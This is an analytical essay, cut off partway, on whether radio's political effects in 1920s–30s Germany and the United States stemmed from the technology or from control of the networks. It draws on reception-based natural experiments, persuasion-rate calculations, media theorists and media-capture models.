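# Control of the Medium versus the Medium Itself in Explaining Radio's Political Effects

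## The question, the broadcasting systems compared, and how radio's effects are measured

Public radio broadcasting began in the early 1920s. In the United States, about 60,000 homes had a set in 1922 and about 12 million had one in 1930, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets*. Germany's first broadcasting companies opened in 1923 and 1924, and by the end of 1933 the country had almost 5 million radio subscriptions. Politicians could now speak to millions of people at home, though listeners could not reply.

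Radio's effect on politics is still disputed, and Germany is the most puzzling case. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Nazi vote grew more slowly where reception was good between 1930 and 1932, when the governments of the Weimar Republic (the German democracy founded in 1919) broadcast their own political news. It also reports that radio helped the Nazis after Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. In the same decade, President Franklin Roosevelt used American radio to win support for his policies, and a Catholic priest, Charles Coughlin, used it to build a mass following. The technology was much the same in all these cases, but the political results were very different. A similar question now applies to AI models that answer political questions, because a small number of companies decide how those models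 behave.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One explanation for radio's political effects is the medium itself, a technology that is inherently fast, cheap per listener, far-reaching and one-way. Another is control, the power to decide who speaks and what they say. A third is listeners' predispositions, or what they believed or felt about a message before they heard it.

If the medium alone explained radio's political effects, those effects should depend on how many people could listen, not on who ran the stations. If radio reduced support for extremists in 1930, it should have done so again in March 1933, and slightly more strongly, since more homes had sets by then. Countries with similar numbers of listeners should also have seen similar political effects.

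If control alone explained radio's political effects, the direction of those effects should depend on who controls the network. A new government that takes over an existing network should be able to reverse the effect within weeks, without building any transmitters. A given broadcast should also influence people about equally wherever they hear it, because on this view the audience contributes nothing to the effect.

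If listeners' predispositions alone determined radio's effects, the same broadcast would persuade people in one town and fail in the next, depending on what they already thought. A change of controller would mostly change which listeners agreed. Survey research on American presidential campaigns in the 1940s suggested this pattern. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recount in *Persuasion*, most respondents came out of months of campaigning more convinced of their original views, and very few switched parties.

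Few people would defend either explanation in its pure form, and the two are hard to separate completely. Radio frequencies are limited in a way that newsprint is not, which is partly why governments in the United States and elsewhere regulated broadcasting more heavily than print. Revolutions in Communication's *Ch 8 Radio* calls this justification the "scarcity rationale". A physical property of the medium therefore helped to concentrate control over it. Control also affected the medium's reach, since once the Nazis controlled German radio, they enlarged its audience by organising mass production of a cheap receiver and exempting more people from the listening fee.

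A useful test therefore has to hold at least one factor constant. When a network changes hands within one country, the transmitters and listeners stay roughly the same, so any abrupt change is probably due to control. When different audiences hear the same broadcast, the medium and controller stay the same while the audience varies. Germany and the United States differed in broadcasting law, programme funding, the number of radio sets and much else, so a direct comparison of the two can illustrate an explanation but can't do much to test one.

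It also helps to distinguish concentration of control (how few people hold it) from who holds it. Both changed in Germany, but at different times.

### Germany: from regional companies to a single state network

The Reichspost, the state postal company, set up nine regional broadcasting companies with private investors in 1923 and 1924. Adena and colleagues report that the companies at first chose their own programmes, which included concerts, plays, poetry, sport, weather and popular lectures. Within months, however, a single news agency, Dradag, produced all their political news. The state soon took a majority stake in Dradag and required its editors to follow official positions.

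In Germany, a 1926 regulation banned political content from radio, especially partisan content. Stations carried no campaign material during the 1928 parliamentary election. For about three years, Germany had a working radio network with almost no political content, which gives researchers a baseline for measuring the effects of what came later.

The ban was relaxed in 1929, when the government campaigned on the air against a referendum proposal. Right-wing parties, including the Nazis, had organised the referendum to oppose the reparations that Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles. From then on, the stations carried more and more political news, lectures and speeches, slanted towards the government and against the extremes. The Communists and Nazis were barred from speaking, while other parties were allowed to. The Nazis were briefly given access in the summer of 1932, when the chancellor,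 Franz von Papen, was seeking closer ties with them.

In the second half of 1932 Papen's government centralised the system by placing the regional companies under Interior Ministry management. The interior minister also ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour" in which ministers could defend their policies in supposedly unpolitical speeches.

Hitler took office on 30 January 1933 and inherited that arrangement. During the March election campaign, the Nazis kept other parties off the air and gave even their coalition partner little airtime. They replaced station employees whom they considered unreliable, and by the autumn their control was complete. A conservative government, hostile to the Nazis at least by its last election campaign, had already made control of radio more concentrated some months before they took it over. It is doubtful that nine separate companies would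 have resisted for long, because the state already supplied their political news.

### The United States: private licences, three networks and a rule for candidates

Most American stations were privately owned and needed a federal licence to broadcast. The Communications Act of 1934 gave the licensing power to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission. Advertisers funded the stations, and listeners paid no fee. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* records that advertisers spent $112.6 million on radio in 1935 and $167.1 million in 1938, more than half of it with the networks in both years. A German household, by contrast, paid a fee of two marks a month, about the price of a newspaper subscription or four hours' wages for an unskilled worker.

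A network supplied the same programmes to stations across the country. The largest was the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) describes as a wholly owned subsidiary of the Radio Corporation of America, a conglomerate that also made radio equipment. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) was its main rival. The Mutual Broadcasting System owned no stations and belonged to its member stations.

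National radio in the United States was privately owned, but access to it was limited. The system was concentrated, though far less than the German one after 1932. At the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network. Among stations permitted to broadcast at any hour, these affiliates accounted for 97.9% of night-time wattage, and the NBC and CBS networks alone had over 85%. Still, a speaker whom NBC turned away could try CBS, then Mutual, and finally buy time from independent stations one by one, while German politicians had no second network to try.

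The Communications Act also contained an equal-opportunity rule for elections, section 315, which survives in amended form in the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office*. In its original version it had three parts:

- A station that let one legally qualified candidate use its facilities had to offer equal opportunities to every other candidate for the same office.
- The station could not censor what the candidates said.
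- No station had to admit any candidate at all.

Under the rule, an American station could not legally have done what Weimar radio did in the spring 1932 election, when it gave the incumbent president airtime and his challengers none. But an equal opportunity to buy time is of little use to a candidate without money. The rule also covered only candidates, so it did not limit a president speaking as president between elections, or a priest who was not running for office.

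### Who had a radio

The radio ownership figures for the two countries come from different kinds of sources and are not perfectly comparable. The German figures, which Adena and colleagues collected, are partly paid subscriptions and partly historians' estimates of households with a set. For the United States, the Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) gives a percentage for 1930, and the bureau's historical series gives the number of homes with a set for the years after that. *USA'S 22,000,000 LISTENERS*, a press report of the time, gave an industry committee's estimate that 74% of families owned a radio at the start of 1936, which implies a total of about 30.9 million families. The American percentages for 1933 and 1934 below are calculated from that total and are approximate. The 1938 percentage is a trade-press figure that the *1938 U.S. Radio Census* (2018) reproduces.

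| Year | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1930–31 | 18.9% of households in the average district (April 1931) | 39% of households (1930) |
| 1933 | 26.5% of households in the average district (April) | 19.3 million homes, about 62% |
| 1934 | 33.3% of households | 20.4 million homes, about 66% |
| 1938 | 65% of households | 26.7 million homes, 82% |

Germany in 1938 had thus reached roughly the level of the United States in 1934. At the time of the last competitive German elections, a clear majority of households had no radio, although several people often listened to one set. This limits how much radio could have directly affected those elections, whoever controlled it.

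The national averages also hide wide differences within countries. Broadcasting, an American trade magazine, reported in December 1931 that 63.3% of families in New Jersey had owned a radio at the 1930 census, against 5.4% in Mississippi. Ten years later the gaps were smaller but still wide. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Sixteenth Census of the United States 1940* (1943) found a radio in 82.8% of occupied homes nationally, 91.9% in the North, 62.1% in the South and 42.1% on southern farms. Its counts by colour give rates of about 87% for white households and 43% for nonwhite ones. In Germany, the district with the fewest subscribers in 1931 had fewer than five per hundred households.

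### Strong and weak reception as a natural experiment

This unevenness gives researchers something to compare, but the comparison can mislead. Radio owners around 1930 were richer and more urban than other people, so any difference in how they voted may have had nothing to do with the broadcasts.

Many later studies therefore start from reception instead of ownership. Two towns with similar populations can receive a station very differently because one is further from the transmitter or behind a ridge, which are differences the voters did not choose. Economists call this kind of comparison a natural experiment because circumstance, not the researcher, determines who gets the treatment.

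The first step is to work out who could hear what. For Germany, Adena and colleagues used the Irregular Terrain Model, an engineering model of how radio waves travel over uneven ground. From the shape of the land and the location, frequency and power of every transmitter, they predicted signal strength at the centre of each of 958 districts and 1,391 cities. They then compared the predictions with actual subscriptions. The relationship is S-shaped, with subscriptions rising only between two thresholds of signal strength. Below the first, the sound is too poor to follow even if the signal improves slightly, and above the second, reception is already good. In 1930, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 2.8 percentage points more households subscribing, against an average of 18.9%. This difference in exposure is real but not large, and all the political effects have to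 come through it.

The method's weak point is that the transmitters were not placed at random. The German authorities put them in or next to big cities to reach the most listeners, and big cities had their own politics and more newspapers and cinemas. In a careless comparison, the effects of living near Berlin or Hamburg would look like effects of radio. One remedy is to use only the part of reception that hills and valleys explain, as Benjamin Olken did in a 2009 study of Indonesia. Much of Germany is too flat for that, so the German estimates also use distance to the transmitter and depend more heavily on statistical adjustment. Adena and colleagues compare districts within the same electoral region and adjust for population, distance to the nearest city of at least 50,000 people, occupations, unemployment, religion and the 1924 vote, which radio could not yet have affected much.

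With elections before and after each change in programming, the researchers can also build the change of controller into the equation. In simplified form, their main model for district i in year t is:

vote share(i,t) = β × slant(t) × exposure(i,t) + district effect(i) + year effect(t) + other controls + error

The district effect accounts for permanent differences between districts, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Slant is the political direction of the broadcasts, which Adena and colleagues set at 0 for 1928, −1 for 1929 to 1932 and +1 once the Nazis were in charge. If β is positive, radio lowered the Nazi vote under the republic and raised it under Hitler. An effect of radio that was the same under every controller would not produce that pattern. The coding is crude, since it treats mild pro-government news and Nazi propaganda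 as equally strong with opposite signs. They chose it because they could tell the direction of the slant from the surviving programme records but not its size, and they also estimate the changes of 1929 and 1933 separately.

Researchers usually check whether the adjustments have worked by running a placebo test, which applies the same analysis to an outcome that radio cannot have caused, such as an election held before political broadcasting existed. If places that would later have good reception already voted differently in 1920, something other than radio sets them apart, and the main result is suspect. Adena and colleagues ran 120 such regressions on elections between 1920 and 1928. One result was statistically significant at the 1% level, four at the 5% level and ten at the 10% level, while chance would give about one, six and twelve. Some of these results linked signal strength in 1933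 to the votes for some nationalist parties in the early 1920s, so the study controls for the 1924 vote.

Passing a placebo test shows that places with good and poor radio reception looked alike before the broadcasts, but it cannot rule out something that affected them differently afterwards. The Great Depression is the obvious concern, because it reached Germany in the same months as political radio. The Depression is a less plausible explanation for a sudden reversal in 1933, because its local effects would have had to reverse in the same weeks that the stations changed hands.

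### The persuasion rate

A difference in votes between places with and without radio says little by itself about how persuasive the broadcasts were. Two points may be a feeble result if everyone was listening and a remarkable one if hardly anyone was. The standard correction is the persuasion rate, the share of exposed people not already convinced whose behaviour the message changed. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as:

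f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the group with access to the message and C is the comparison group. The y terms are the shares of each group that do what the message urges, and the e terms are the shares that receive it. The last term, y0, is the share that would have acted that way without the message. Researchers can rarely observe y0, so they generally use yC instead.

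In an invented example, 50% of voters in towns with good reception hear a party's broadcasts and 24% vote for it. In towns with poor reception, 10% hear them and 20% vote for it. The votes differ by 4 points and exposure by 40 points, so the effect per exposed voter is 4/40, or 10%. But a fifth of voters would have supported the party anyway and could not be won over. Dividing by the remaining 0.8 gives a persuasion rate of 12.5%. Solving for y0 instead of approximating it with yC gives 12.3%, so the approximation makes little difference here. If the gap in exposure were only 10 points, the same 4-point difference in votes would mean a persuasion rate of 50%.

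The correction brings seemingly inconsistent results closer together. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list three studies of partisan news whose raw effects on the vote were 0.4 points for the American cable channel Fox News, 2.2 for the Russian television station NTV and 11.2 for free subscriptions to the *Washington Post*. The corresponding persuasion rates are 11.6%, 10.2% and 20%.

Such figures are easy to overinterpret because they are very sensitive to the assumed number of listeners, which for early radio is partly guesswork. In 1931 a CBS researcher assumed three listeners per set, while the Census Bureau's average family had 4.1 members. With the 17.3 million sets that he estimated, as Broadcasting reported, the potential American audience is 52 million on the first number and more than 70 million on the second. The German rates likewise depend on an assumption about how many voters shared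 each subscription. The definition of the message matters just as much. The 10.2% for NTV measures its success in getting people to vote for the opposition. When researchers later defined the station's message as "do not vote for the government party", the rate was 65%, a figure that Adena and colleagues cite. Putting voters off a party is easier than winning them for another, partly because staying at home counts as a success.

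Jun and Lee (2022) raise a deeper objection in *Identifying the effect of persuasion*. The formula takes an effect measured on people who listen because reception happens to be good and divides it by the share of unconvinced people in the whole population, which is a different group. If the people who tune in when they can are also the easiest to persuade, the result overstates how persuasive the message would be for everyone, and in extreme cases it can exceed 100%. Jun and Lee show that the data establish only a lower bound, equal to the usual figure multiplied by the difference in exposure. In the invented example, that is 12.5% × 0.4, or 5%. They consider comparisons of the usual rate across different studies generally invalid. That seems right for fine distinctions, and it is a reason to give more weight to the direction of an effect, and to whether it changes sign, than to whether one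 country's radio scored 10% and another's 20%.

Their analysis also shows that the rate equals the share of people persuaded only if the message never backfires, meaning that it drives nobody away from what it urges. If a broadcast wins over 6 listeners in 100 and repels 2, the votes show only the net gain of 4, the same as if it had won over 20 and repelled 16. This is a practical problem in studying Nazi radio, because in some German towns the anti-Semitic broadcasts seem to have repelled more people than they won over.

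## Theories that credit the medium and theories that credit its controllers

Most theories of radio's political power are older than the reception studies, and their proponents seldom measured an audience. But they did propose mechanisms that can be checked. Some proponents attributed the power to the technology itself, either to its reach or to the sound of a human voice. Others attributed it to whoever decides what goes on the air.

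### Did radio bring Hitler to power?

Joseph Goebbels, who controlled German radio as Hitler's propaganda minister, credited the medium itself with helping the Nazis to power. In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (1933), a speech opening a radio exhibition that August, he said the Nazis could not have taken power, or used it as they had, without the radio and the aeroplane. He thought radio put a movement in touch with the whole nation at once, regardless of class or religion.

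The obvious objection to this claim is that the republic's governments had kept Hitler off the air during his rise. The rest of the speech also fits the claim poorly. Goebbels complained that the old regime had used radio for politics only reluctantly, and the two broadcasts he offered as proof of its power, on 21 March and 1 May 1933, both came after Hitler's appointment. He attributed their success mainly to tight centralisation, good reporting and topicality, and centralisation is a matter of who controls the medium. He also had a reason to promote radio, since the exhibition launched a cheap receiver and a campaign to double the number of listeners. His claim is believable as an account of how the Nazis used power, but the aeroplane, which carried Hitler between rallies in 1932, is a better candidate for explaining how they won it.

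Thirty years later, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan made a similar claim in *Understanding Media* (1964), though he took no interest in what the Nazis broadcast. He wrote that Hitler owed his political existence directly to radio and public-address systems, and that Hitler's thoughts "were of very little consequence". He argued that centuries of print had trained people to think as detached individuals, and that radio undid this training by surrounding them with sound and reviving an older, tribal sense of belonging. He thought England and America had some immunity, and Germany much less, because literacy and industry had shaped every part of English and American life.

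McLuhan's theory rests on an unusual definition of a medium's "message" as the change of scale, pace or pattern that the medium introduces into human affairs. Railways, for example, created new kinds of cities whatever freight they carried. The broadcasting executive David Sarnoff held that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves and that everything depends on how they are used. McLuhan dismissed this view, replying that one could say the same of the smallpox virus. The dispute is over whether his reply also holds for radio, which, unlike smallpox, can carry benign programmes.

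The definition is hard to fault as a narrow claim about scale, since radio did let one person address a nation, whoever that person was. But McLuhan went further, holding that radio's effects are "quite independent of its programming". He concluded that controls on content are futile and that the only effective control would be to ration the quantity of a medium. If a network's political effect reversed when its programmes changed but its transmitters did not, that would be strong evidence against him. The German reversal that Adena and colleagues report is such a case, if it holds up.

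The argument from literacy is even weaker. Almost all German adults could read by 1900, and printing with movable type had begun in Mainz. McLuhan could answer that he meant a whole culture's saturation with print, not just the ability to read, but he offered no way to measure it. He also described radio as a force for collectivism and, a few pages later, as a decentralising and pluralistic one, so his theory can fit nearly any election result.

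McLuhan himself quoted the objection about timing. Paul Lazarsfeld, the sociologist who led much of the early American research on radio audiences, had written that Hitler gained control almost in spite of radio, which his enemies ran at the time. Lazarsfeld allowed that a government with a monopoly could shape opinion by repeating itself and shutting out other views, but he called these "monopolistic effects" and warned against drawing any conclusion from them about radio as such. McLuhan dismissed this as "helpless unawareness" of what radio is, which doesn't answer the objection. His mention of public-address systems comes closer to an answer, because Hitler did have loudspeakers at his rallies, although a loudspeaker in a hall reaches people who have already decided to come.

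### What a voice heard by millions does to each listener

The American psychologists Cantril and Allport gave a more careful account of the medium in *The Psychology of Radio* (1935), describing two influences that pull the listener in opposite directions.

Cantril and Allport described two opposing influences on radio listeners. The first comes from knowing that millions of other people are hearing the same words, which they called an "impression of universality". It makes an opinion feel safe to hold, and skilful radio speakers encourage it by telling the audience how large it is. Cantril and Allport argued that radio can in this way make people think like a crowd even though they are physically apart. The second influence comes from being at home, where no neighbour is clapping, nobody expects politeness, and a listener can argue back, play cards or switch off. People listening at home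 are "less crowdish, more critical and individualistic".

The book illustrates the second influence with an evangelist's meeting in Boston. When the main hall filled, the organisers sent the overflow to a hall directly below, which was nearly as large and had a good loudspeaker. The two audiences looked much alike, but people upstairs sang, laughed and applauded, while almost nobody downstairs did. When the evangelist asked everyone who was glad he was in town to raise a hand, nearly 1,500 people did so in the main hall and two in the lower one. The collection brought in silver and banknotes upstairs and mostly small change downstairs. As far as the observer could tell, nobody from the lower hall joined the converts.

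This is something like an early natural experiment, and its result is some evidence against the idea that a voice from a loudspeaker is hypnotic. Cantril and Allport interpreted it cautiously. The evangelist was addressing the people he could see, and those below knew it and felt left out. A speaker trained for radio would have talked to the audience he could not see. The evidence also comes from one evening in one city, with no record of what anyone believed a week later.

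Since the two influences conflict, the theory makes no firm prediction about votes, but it does make some smaller predictions. If the impression of universality moves people, a speech should persuade more listeners when they believe millions are tuned in. And if a shared broadcast makes people think and feel alike, a broadcast that pushed one town towards a party and another away from it would count against the theory.

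Cantril and Allport were less careful about politics. Radio crosses borders and social classes and brings the same concert to a farm and a city, so they called it by nature an agent of democracy and "inherently" a foe of Fascism. They knew that dictators were using it successfully, but said this perverted its natural properties. That makes their claim impossible to test, because they could count any democratic use as evidence for it and dismiss any dictatorial use as a perversion. Their use of the word "democracy" is also odd, since listeners who all hear the same thing are equal in what they receive but have no say in what they hear.

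By the third chapter of *The Psychology of Radio* (1935), Cantril and Allport had mostly come round to crediting radio's controllers rather than the medium. They argued that what American listeners hear, "and therefore much of what [they think]", would be different if somebody else paid for the programmes, and that almost none of radio's psychology makes sense apart from the political and economic system around it. *Mapping the New Mental World Created by Radio* (Pandora, 1998) places the book among several critiques of science and society that social scientists wrote in the 1930s, and one of the book's aims was to draw attention to this political and economic background.

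The German philosopher Theodor Adorno reached a darker view partly through the same circle of researchers. *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination* recounts how Adorno, who had fled the Nazis, joined the Princeton Radio Research Project in 1938. Lazarsfeld directed it, Cantril was a co-director, and Adorno ran the part on music. He read listeners' letters to an educational station in the Midwest that broadcast classical music. The letters were enthusiastic in nearly identical terms, echoed the announcer's phrases, and said nothing specific about the music. Adorno concluded that radio was standardising people's responses while letting them feel they had chosen freely.

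The letters are weak evidence for that. Few listeners write to a station, those who do tend to be admirers, and admirers use stock phrases in any medium. Adorno had no comparison group, such as letters from concert-goers, and he distrusted the kind of audience measurement that might have supplied one.

Adorno took the idea into *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which he wrote with Max Horkheimer in Los Angeles in the early 1940s. They contrasted the telephone, which lets each subscriber speak, with radio, which turns everyone into a listener with no way to reply. In Nazi Germany, they argued, Hitler's voice came out of loudspeakers everywhere, and this presence alone gave it authority, whatever the speeches said. Ströhl's *“There was nothing to say”: Bertolt Brecht and the radio* quotes a sentence from the book that compares what broadcasting did for the Nazi cause with what the printing press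 did for the Reformation. Goebbels had drawn the same parallel in his exhibition speech.

If a voice gains authority just by being heard everywhere, hostile listeners should become less hostile as loudspeakers multiply. Evidence that they became more hostile would count against the theory. Horkheimer and Adorno, however, never credited the medium alone. Adorno had watched Alfred Hugenberg, a right-wing party politician, build a communications empire in the Weimar years. Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, notes that this concentration of culture in reactionary hands led Adorno to think about media and fascism. The same article mentions his point that a leader can use mass culture to appear as a disinterested authority above the parties. The supposedly unpolitical "Government Hour" of 1932 aimed at much the same effect, and it depended on control of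 the stations.

### One-way by arrangement

In *The radio as a communications apparatus*, the playwright Bertolt Brecht (1932) rejected an assumption that all these accounts share, that radio by nature only carries speech from broadcasters to listeners. He argued that a receiver and a transmitter are closely related devices, and that radio could in principle have been a vast system of channels in which listeners also spoke, but people had made it a distribution system. As Ströhl recounts, Brecht urged broadcasters to turn it into a means of exchange, and told anyone who found this utopian to ask why it was utopian. His own answer was that the people who ran society had no use for a radio that let listeners reply.

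Brecht was partly right. Amateurs were sending as well as receiving before there was an industry, and McLuhan credits their petitions with getting broadcasting facilities built. But as Ströhl points out, Brecht never explained how a two-way system would work. Two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so millions of households could not all have broadcast. Attention is limited too, since nobody can listen to a million speakers. Some imbalance between speakers and listeners was therefore unavoidable, but governments and companies chose to make it very large. So one-way communication is partly a property of the medium and partly a result of control.

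Ithiel de Sola Pool, an American political scientist, made a related argument from law in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983). The United States had three sets of rules for communication. Anyone could print without a licence. A telephone company was a common carrier, obliged to carry everybody's messages at a published price. A broadcaster needed a licence, but could then choose who spoke. Interference explains why someone had to allocate frequencies, but not why the law let licence-holders choose the speakers. Congress could have made stations common carriers that sold time to anyone, but it expressly declined to in the Communications Act of 1934.

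Pool thought technology mattered. He argued that freedom does better where the means of communication are cheap and widely scattered, and that central control is easier where they are scarce and expensive. This is a claim about the cost of control, which economists have since analyzed mathematically.

### What it costs to keep outlets quiet

Media capture occurs when a government or owner succeeds in making outlets suppress or distort the news. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat gave the standard model in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006). In their model, a government has something to hide, several outlets have found out, and the government offers each of them money or favours to stay silent.

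Suppose the story is worth 12, in extra sales and advertising, to an outlet that breaks it alone, and that outlets breaking it together divide the 12 equally. If there is only one outlet, the government must pay it 12 to keep quiet. If there are four, the government must pay each of them 12, or 48 in total. Each would earn only 3 if they all reported, but once the other three have agreed to keep quiet, the fourth can break the story alone and earn the full 12.

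| Independent outlets | Each earns if all report | Each can earn by reporting alone | Cost of silencing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 48 |

Paying off three of the four would be money wasted, since the public would hear the story anyway. A government that values silence at 30 will therefore buy two outlets but not three. Bribes also have to be disguised, for instance as a favourable regulation, and some of their value gets lost on the way. If the government must spend 1.5 to deliver a benefit of 1, even two outlets cost 36. In general, capture pays when

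n × t × a < r

where n is the number of independent outlets, t is what the government spends to deliver a benefit of 1, a is the value of breaking the story alone, and r is what silence is worth to the government.

Peru under President Alberto Fujimori is an unusually well-documented example because his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records and filmed himself paying people. John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), found that he typically paid the owner of a television channel about a hundred times as much in bribes as he paid a politician. Montesinos did not bribe one small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and the government fell within months.

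The model depends on some strong assumptions. The outlets must have separate owners, because one owner of all four could sell the story only once and would settle for about 12. The owners must care more about earning money from the audience than about keeping the government in power, and they must be able to prove the story. If the audience is smaller than expected, or if owners act together, the government pays less, so 48 is the most the four outlets could extract together. If each benefit of 1 still cost the government 1.5 to provide, delivering 48 would cost it 72. The model concerns keeping news out and does not explain how a broadcaster wins people over to a cause.

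The condition about separate owners matters for Germany. Its nine regional radio companies would be a high number in the first column, but they all took their political news from Dradag, the state-controlled agency, so there was only one independent outlet for political news, or arguably none.

The Besley-Prat model's largest assumption is that the government has to pay outlets for their silence. Suppose instead that it can withdraw a licence worth 20 to its holder. A believable threat to do so outweighs the 12 that an outlet could earn from the story, and costs almost nothing as long as everyone obeys. Silencing four outlets then costs only slightly more than silencing one, because the government needs extra officials to watch them. The Nazis did not need such threats for long. The editors' introduction to Goebbels's *Zwei Reden über die Aufgaben des Reichsministeriums für Volksaufklärung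 und Propaganda* (1933), two speeches on the tasks of his new ministry, describes how the regime dissolved the existing broadcasting companies and replaced them with stations of the Reich. In the model, having many owners protects the news only while something else, such as courts or a constitution, keeps the government from using force.

A government that controls the media by force still cannot make people listen, and Scott Gehlbach and Konstantin Sonin include this limit in their model in *Government Control of the Media* (2014). In the model, a government wants citizens to do something that serves its aims but may not serve their own, and it can own outlets or pay private ones for slant. More slant makes each broadcast more useful to the government but less informative, so fewer people tune in. If heavy propaganda persuaded 5% of 2 million listeners, it would win over 100,000 people,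 while a milder version that persuaded 3% of 5 million would win over 150,000. Losing listeners also reduces advertising revenue, so Gehlbach and Sonin find that a large advertising market reduces slant. But it also gives the government more reason to take over private outlets, because it would otherwise have to compensate the owners for their losses. Governments intent on mobilising people slant the news more and are more likely to own the media.

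Politicians of the time acted as if they understood the constraint. Goebbels told the radio exhibition that he wanted entertainment, games and music on the air, not only partisan material. President Herbert Hoover had met the same constraint in 1932, when his campaign speech ran well past its hour and displaced a popular comedian. Cantril and Allport report that sixty stations received 6,000 telephone protests.

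### How a medium changes the price of control

Brecht and Pool argued that people had chosen how radio was arranged, but they did not show that every arrangement was equally easy. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner distinguished two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a technology requires a certain political order. His example is the atomic bomb, because any state that owns one has to keep it under a strict chain of command. The second is that a technology merely suits a certain order. Advocates of solar power said that it suited decentralised democracy, although a dictatorship can put up solar panels too.

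Radio does not require dictatorship, or even state ownership. Cantril and Allport tabulated who owned the stations in 17 countries in 1932. Private owners ran 607 stations in the United States, a public corporation ran 21 in Britain, and the government ran 30 in Germany. Dividing their counts of sets by their counts of stations gives roughly 28,000 sets per station in the United States, 124,000 in Germany and 250,000 in Britain. These ratios are only a rough measure of concentration, since some stations were far more powerful than others. Even so, British radio was at least as concentrated as German radio, and Britain stayed a democracy.

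It is much more plausible that radio suits central control. A transmitter is expensive and hard to move, and an illegal one reveals its position whenever it is on the air, whereas a printer can carry a small press to another cellar. Receivers are cheap, and one more listener costs the station nothing. A government that wants to reach everyone and keep others off the air needs to seize only a few dozen buildings. The Nazi propagandist Eugen Hadamovsky (1933) headed the radio chapter of *Propaganda and National Power* with a line from Mussolini calling radio the most powerful instrument that technology had ever given to governments. But radio waves also cross borders, so foreign stations are hard to shut out.

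The German press offers a rough check on this argument. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, Germany had about 4,700 newspapers when Hitler took office, and the Nazis controlled fewer than 3% of them. The new government shut down the Communist and Social Democratic papers within months. It dealt with the others more slowly, through a law on editors in October 1933 and forced sales that went on for years. The previous government had already centralised the radio network, so the Nazis could use it in the March election campaign. The regime was equally ruthless in both cases, so much of the difference in speed probably comes from the number of outlets. The American count of 607 stations suggests that it is less clear how much the number of outlets depends on physics.

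The medium and its controller can therefore both be responsible for the same effect. In the equation that Adena and colleagues estimate, the political effect depends on slant multiplied by exposure. Doubling the share of people who can hear the broadcasts doubles the effect, whichever side is speaking, and reversing the slant reverses it. If either is zero, there is no effect. The total therefore can't be divided into a percentage due to each, just as a field's area can't be divided into a part due to its length and a part due to its width.

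Researchers can still use a change of government to test whether the direction of radio's influence follows the controller. They cannot use it to measure how far the technology had made the network worth seizing and easy to seize, because that did not change when the new government took over.

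## Germany, 1928 to 1933: the same radio network under different controllers

Germany held five parliamentary elections between May 1928 and March 1933. Radio broadcasts were nonpolitical during the first campaign, favored the government against the Nazis in the next three, and promoted the Nazis in the last. Adena and colleagues used this sequence to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote under each controller, by comparing about 950 districts where reception varied. The change in 1933 is the most informative because the stations switched sides within days, while the transmitters, receivers and listeners stayed almost the same.

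### Who spoke on the air

Adena and colleagues documented the change in content by listing the radio appearances of ministers, members of parliament and party representatives from 1923 to the eve of the March 1933 election. The number of appearances jumped in 1929 and kept rising.

The 1929 jump came with the government's campaign against the referendum on reparations. On 9 October the interior minister, Carl Severing, told listeners that the proposal relied on "completely false premises" and concealed crucial facts. Stations had already been keeping extremists off the air before then. In the 1925 presidential election, two candidates spoke on the radio, but the stations refused the Communist, Ernst Thälmann.

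| Election | Appearances by Nazis | Appearances for the government | Nazi share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | none | no campaign broadcasts | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | none | shared airtime with the other major parties | 18.3% |
| July 1932 | 3 | 16 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | none | 17 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 28 | the same 28, and 12 by the Nazis' coalition partner | 43.9% |

Nazi politicians gave three radio talks in the summer of 1932, two by Gregor Strasser and one by Goebbels, all in June. Apart from those, Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio once in ten years, and Hitler never had. In the five weeks before the March 1933 election, Hitler spoke 16 times, or about every other day.

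In an earlier draft of the study, *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2013), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues add that the stations relayed Nazi marches and rallies to make the movement seem hugely popular. This was a deliberate use of the "impression of universality" that Cantril and Allport would describe in 1935.

Counting appearances is a rough measure. It gives a short talk the same weight as the relay of a whole rally, and it leaves out ordinary news bulletins, which were probably the larger part of what listeners heard about politics. But the change in 1933 was so large that a finer measure would hardly alter the conclusion.

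### How the Nazi vote responded

Adena and colleagues found no significant relationship between radio reception and the 1928 vote for the Nazis or any other party. The Nazi result means little by itself, because the party won only 2.6% of the vote and radio could hardly have lowered that. The results for the larger parties are more informative, since radio could have either raised or lowered their votes.

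By September 1930 the Nazi vote had risen steeply, but it had risen less where reception was good. Adena and colleagues measured reception mainly by a predicted subscription rate, meaning the share of households that one would expect to subscribe given the strength of the signal. Where this rate was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazis gained 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930. (They chose 8.2 points because it was one standard deviation of actual subscriptions across districts in 1932.)

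A second estimate compares each district with itself over time. The network grew from one high-power transmitter in September 1930 to three in April 1932 and six in March 1933. Over the three elections of 1930 and 1932, the Nazis did worse than expected in districts where reception improved, by 1.9 points for the same 8.2-point difference. Because the broadcasts kept roughly the same slant throughout, this estimate isolates the effect of reaching more people.

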